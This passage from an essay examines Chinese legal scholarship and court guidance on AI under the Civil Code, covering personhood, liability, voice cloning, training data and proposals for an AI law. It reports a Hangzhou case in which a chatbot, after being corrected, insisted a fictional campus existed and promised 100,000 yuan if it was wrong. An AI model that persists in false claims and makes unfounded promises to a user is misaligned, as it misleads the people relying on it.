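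Fang and Cao's deeper complaint was that the draft mixed the protection of dignity with commercial interests. It let people license their names despite the ban on transferring personality rights, and it gave companies some of the same rights. Fang and Cao wanted to put commercial uses and company names in a separate part on special property rights, but lawmakers kept the mixed arrangement.

Peng and Li, who largely approve of the book, defend the result. They argue that an actor who licenses her portrait grants the financial benefit of her fame but keeps her interest in her dignity. They find personal data harder to fit into this scheme, because one person's data has no obvious price and the law gives people no good way to share in its value. As a stopgap, they suggest that courts award damages for emotional harm even when it is not serious. This would help victims but stretch the wording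 of the tort book, which requires serious harm.

### From proposing laws to interpreting them

These disputes are now mostly about what the articles mean rather than whether to enact them. Wang and Gong described the same change across civil law scholarship in 2021, when scholars turned from proposing legislation to interpreting the Code. They urged readers to interpret Book Four in favour of dignity when dignity and property interests conflict.

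Chen Jinghui (2022), in *隐私的价值独特性*, doubts that scholars can separate the two tasks so neatly. Chen, also at Renmin, argues that even after a statute has passed, people still need to ask why the law should protect personal information, because the answer affects how they read the statute. Wang's own method supports Chen's argument, since a judge who weighs the official's privacy against public scrutiny has to decide what each is worth.

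## How did Wang come to write about AI, and what does Wang argue?

Wang came to write about artificial intelligence through his work on privacy. He had long argued that new technology made people's lives easier to expose, and AI gave him new examples of this problem.

### From privacy to AI

Wang (2018) discussed legal personhood, personality rights, data, intellectual property and tort liability in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, an article on the challenges AI poses for civil law. The article came out shortly before the August 2018 draft that contained the separate personality rights book. It does not mention that book, but in it Wang urged the Code's drafters to write rules for AI.

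Many of Wang's examples concerned privacy. Drones could now spy inside someone's room, like the camera tied to a fly in a storybook, and the victim often could not find out who was flying the drone. In one Chinese case, criminals used AI to read the codes that websites use to block automated programs, and then stole personal data. Wang noted that the General Part protected personal information but had no rule on how AI systems collect it.

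In his 2020 essay on the Code's features, Wang defended rules instead of asking for them, because the law had changed more than his opinions since the earlier text. He explained that lawmakers had banned forged likenesses in Article 1019 because AI face-swapping had already harmed people. He also thought AI had made protecting voices more important.

An English article, Wang (2022), in *New Challenges Posed by Robots to China's Civil Code*, calls for an updated Code that keeps pace with AI. This is weak evidence that Wang already found the new Code out of date, because the abstract closely follows that of the 2018 article, written when the Code was still a draft.

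Wang then turned to generative AI. In 2023, he published *生成式人工智能侵权的法律应对*, on legal responses to the harm it causes. Wang (2026) returned to the subject in *再论生成式人工智能的侵权风险及其应对*, published in *Guangdong Social Sciences* as part of a section he hosted on the Civil Code and AI. His conclusions aren't clear from the titles alone. The 2018 and 2020 texts set out positions, but they predate today's chatbots and are a poor guide to his current view of the companies that run them.

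### Can a machine be a legal person?

A legal person can be a company as well as a human being. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, and some Chinese scholars wanted to give AI a limited legal personality. Wang opposed this for the time being. He argued that robots are things people make, that their algorithms determine what they do, and that they cannot think independently as humans can. He added that they cannot hold rights or carry duties on their own, so their creators or managers should pay for any harm the robots cause.

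The second argument is circular, because a company could not hold rights either until the law allowed it to. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, saw no obstacle in legal principle to making AI a legal person. He suggested compulsory insurance could compensate victims, much as a company's registered capital backs its debts. But he also thought existing law was adequate and the change was not urgent, so his practical position was close to Wang's. Wang accepted that personhood might become feasible if machines came to match or surpass human thought.

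Wang was less consistent about what robots could already do. He wrote that they had some consciousness of their own and could make simple declarations of intent (statements meant to have legal effect, such as accepting an offer), but in the next paragraph he denied that they could think for themselves. A court in Hangzhou later had to decide whether a chatbot can make such a declaration.

### The chatbot that offered 100,000 yuan

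On 29 June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. He corrected it, but the chatbot insisted the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. It admitted the error only after he supplied the university's admissions information, and then suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company behind the app. 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, reports that the company denied that it had made any promise, was at fault or had caused any actual loss.

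The court dismissed the claim. It held that AI is not a legal person and cannot declare intent, and that the offer did not count as the company's declaration either. CTILS's English summary, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, adds that the user could not reasonably rely on the offer because generative AI's answers are uncertain. Wang's 2018 article supports the holding that AI is not a legal person, but not the holding that it cannot declare intent. If a robot can make a simple declaration of intent, someone still has to decide whether it binds the company that runs the robot.

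The user also argued that the false answer had misled and harmed him. Producers are liable for defective products even without fault, so this raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is a product. The court treated it as a service, which Sixth Tone explains means that a user must prove both fault and actual harm. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the court reasoned that generative AI has no single specific purpose and that nobody could practically test it against a quality standard. The court also thought that the provider could not fully foresee or control the answers, that the answers did not normally pose a high risk, and that no-fault liability could burden providers unreasonably.

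This reasoning is convincing for a general chatbot answering a question about a university, but weaker for an app sold to check whether two medicines are safe together, because the app has a specific purpose, its answers can be tested against a standard, and its mistakes are obviously dangerous.

The company had used accuracy measures common in the industry and warned users that answers could be wrong. The lawyers Seagull Song and Wang Mo report that the court considered this reasonable care. They date the ruling to December 2025, while another lawyer, Ivy Liang, dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

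### Fault or no fault?

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court gave all Chinese courts guidance on such disputes in *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a set of 24 articles known as "opinions". The opinions tell judges how to apply existing law and carry considerable practical authority. *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that they are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation.

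Under Article 3 of the opinions, fault liability applies unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, and what its developer or provider did, and could have done, to prevent harm. They should also consider what the user could foresee and control. Wang favours a similar weighing of factors under Article 998 of the Code, but the court weighs these factors only to decide whether someone was at fault. The claimant must still prove the other elements of liability.

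Wang's 2018 article leans more towards product liability, though its examples are physical machines. In one, a robot at a 2016 Shenzhen trade fair reportedly smashed a glass display without any command, and one person was injured. Wang first said that product and tort law would make a robot's creator or manager pay. Later in the article, he argued that the program's inventor should be liable instead, because a robot runs on its own algorithms and blaming the manufacturer would be too simple. He admitted that the inventor could be hard to identify when several firms had written the program.

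He had a similar difficulty with driverless cars. If the car itself broke down, Wang would let the victim claim from the driver under existing traffic law. If the driving software failed, he thought it unfair for the driver to pay for everything, but he did not say how to divide the cost. He proposed compulsory insurance so that victims would still receive compensation. The opinions have separate provisions on AI products and on accidents involving self-driving and driver-assistance cars, so the Hangzhou approach to chatbots does not settle these cases.

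In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) argues for a stricter rule when AI produces false information about someone. If the defendant is a business that processes personal data, he would presume it was at fault unless it proves it took proper care. Other defendants would face ordinary fault liability.

A teacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a convicted thief cannot inspect how the company trained and tested the chatbot. Zhu's rule requires the company, which has that evidence, to produce it. The rule is also compatible with the opinions, which leave statutory presumptions of fault in place. China's Personal Information Protection Law already contains such a presumption for data processors, but it is harder to say whether a chatbot's false sentence counts as processing personal data.

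Providers sometimes lose under the present rules. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (Jiang Peishan, 2026), a report from the court's own newspaper, mentions a court that held a provider liable after its AI generated a false criminal charge. That result need not conflict with the Hangzhou ruling, because an applicant can check a university's website, while a person falsely accused of a crime may never have used the chatbot and may not know what other users see.

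### What must a provider do after a complaint?

The notice rule in Article 1195 of the Code requires an online service to act once a rights holder reports infringing content, or share liability for the harm. The rule was designed for material that a website can delete, such as a defamatory post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there may be nothing to remove.

Article 7 of the opinions adapts the rule by requiring the provider to stop generating the infringing content. The complaint must include initial evidence and the rights holder's real identity. A user who deliberately prompts the chatbot to defame someone is liable, and after a complaint the provider may also have to block the prompts involved.

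The court's drafting group justified this by analogy, citing strong similarities between harm from generative AI and older kinds of online infringement. Xu Wei (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, argues that the notice rule applies to generative AI directly, without analogy, because it is a ground for holding a service liable and not an exemption from liability. He would accept chat records and screenshots as evidence and let people other than the rights holder complain. He also thinks the duty to prevent a repeat should have a time limit and depend on what the technology can do. These limits are sensible, since a model may produce the same accusation in different words.

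Under Article 1197 of the Code, a service is also liable, even without a complaint, if it knew or should have known that a user was violating someone's rights through it and did nothing. The opinions have no separate article on this, but Jiang reports that the court's judicial committee, its highest decision-making body, would not rule out using Article 1197 against AI companies.

Xu Wei (2025) is more lenient about damages. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, he argues that damages against providers should be low and should not usually cover emotional distress, because the provider was merely careless when the content appeared and a private chat often reaches few people. He would instead have the provider send a correction to users who saw the false statement. A correction would often help more than a small payment, but counting readers can understate the harm. The teacher could lose a job over one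 false answer if its only reader is an employer deciding whether to hire her.

Wang did not discuss the notice rule for AI in 2018 or 2020. In the 2020 essay he emphasised a different remedy, the personality rights injunction under Article 997, which he said could make a website delete or block a post or cut links to it. Article 8 of the opinions applies this injunction to AI. Jiang's reason is that victims of face-swapping and voice cloning struggle to gather evidence, find somewhere to complain and pay for a lawsuit, and an ordinary judgment often comes too late.

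### Copied faces and voices

Wang and the court agree most clearly on copied faces and voices. In 2018 Wang warned that AI products could imitate a person's voice, expressions and gestures, and argued that doing so without consent could violate personality rights. Article 1023 of the Code later protected voices but did not specify how recognisable a voice must be to qualify.

Article 4 of the opinions partly fills that gap. It protects people when someone trains AI on their voice without consent and produces a synthetic voice that others can recognise as theirs, and it mentions tone, intonation and manner of speaking. But if a company hires an impressionist who sounds like a famous actor and trains its system on the impressionist's voice, Article 4 does not clearly apply, because the actor's own voice was never in the training material. Wang's 2020 reading of Article 1023 is broader, since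 he listed unlawful imitation as a possible violation in itself.

The same article of the opinions covers using or publishing recognisable digital copies of a person's face without consent. Anyone who makes such a copy say something false and damaging also violates the person's right to reputation. At the judicial committee's request, the drafters added a provision that lets close relatives sue over unauthorised digital versions of the dead.

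Article 5 covers the kind of spying that worried Wang in 2018. Using AI to film or listen in on someone's private space generally violates privacy unless that person clearly agrees. So does using AI to combine someone's phone number, online accounts and social media posts to uncover private information.

### Training on other people's data

Wang also warned in 2018 that robots were collecting personal information on a large scale and building it into their programs. He wanted new rules against illegal collection, leaks and sales, but did not say when a company could train a model on information that people had already made public.

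Article 6 of the opinions generally allows such training within a reasonable scope, unless the person has clearly refused. Training that would significantly affect someone's rights needs consent where the law requires it. Judges must consider how sensitive the information is and what use the person could have expected when publishing it. For example, someone who describes an illness in a support group probably does not expect a company to train a model on it.

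This is closer to a proposal by Wang's Renmin colleague Zhang Xinbao than to anything in the 2018 article. In *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, Zhang Xinbao (2024) argued for reading the law generously so that developers could use public personal information, while still requiring consent for non-public information. He also wanted to let providers defend themselves by showing they had complied with regulators' requirements.

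Wang went further than the court on copyright. He argued in 2018 that a robot's owner should hold the rights in what it creates, and that storing protected works for training could amount to illegal copying. The ownership rule suits a painting robot in its owner's studio better than a chatbot, where one company owns the model and millions of people write the prompts. The court left open whether copyright protects AI-generated work and when training on protected works is fair. Jiang reports that the court will first guide judges through example cases and answers to their questions.

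The court did address works that copy someone else's. In *以人为本智能向善*, another report from the court's newspaper, Liu Xinyuan (2026) explains that judges should consider where the training data came from, how much each party contributed and profited, and what precautions each took.

### Did the court consult Wang?

No public evidence shows that Wang advised the court on AI. The court set up its drafting group in 2025 and consulted local courts, industry representatives, government departments and scholars, but its published accounts do not name the scholars. Wang sits on the court's international commercial expert committee, but that committee deals with other disputes.

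The similarities between Wang's writing and the court's opinions do not prove that he influenced the court. Wang and the court were interpreting the same Code, and any careful reader of Article 1023 would expect it to cover a cloned voice.

### Does China need an AI law?

China had no dedicated AI law when the court issued its opinions in September 2026, so judges relied on the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes. In his 2018 article, Wang wanted AI rules in the Code but did not call for a standalone AI statute.

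Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, thinks it is still somewhat early for a unified AI statute. Mei argues that lawmakers are still changing how they think about the subject, and that law can respond to technology only slowly and to a limited extent. Mei also thinks a unified statute should offer something new and systematic, built around deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines. This is a good argument against passing a law that merely repeats the Civil Code, but waiting leaves judges to settle questions that a legislature could debate in public.

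Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes the opposite view in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*. She argues that rules scattered across many statutes leave some problems uncovered and regulate others twice, and proposes a dedicated law whose main purpose would be to build trust. Other scholars have already written an AI Model Law and released its third version in March 2025 at a forum run by a branch of the China Law Society, as Yang Xingfang (2025) reports in *让知产力绽放新质生产力*.

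The government is moving slowly towards legislation. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the June issue of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, describes China as committed to doing more research on an AI law and drafting one.
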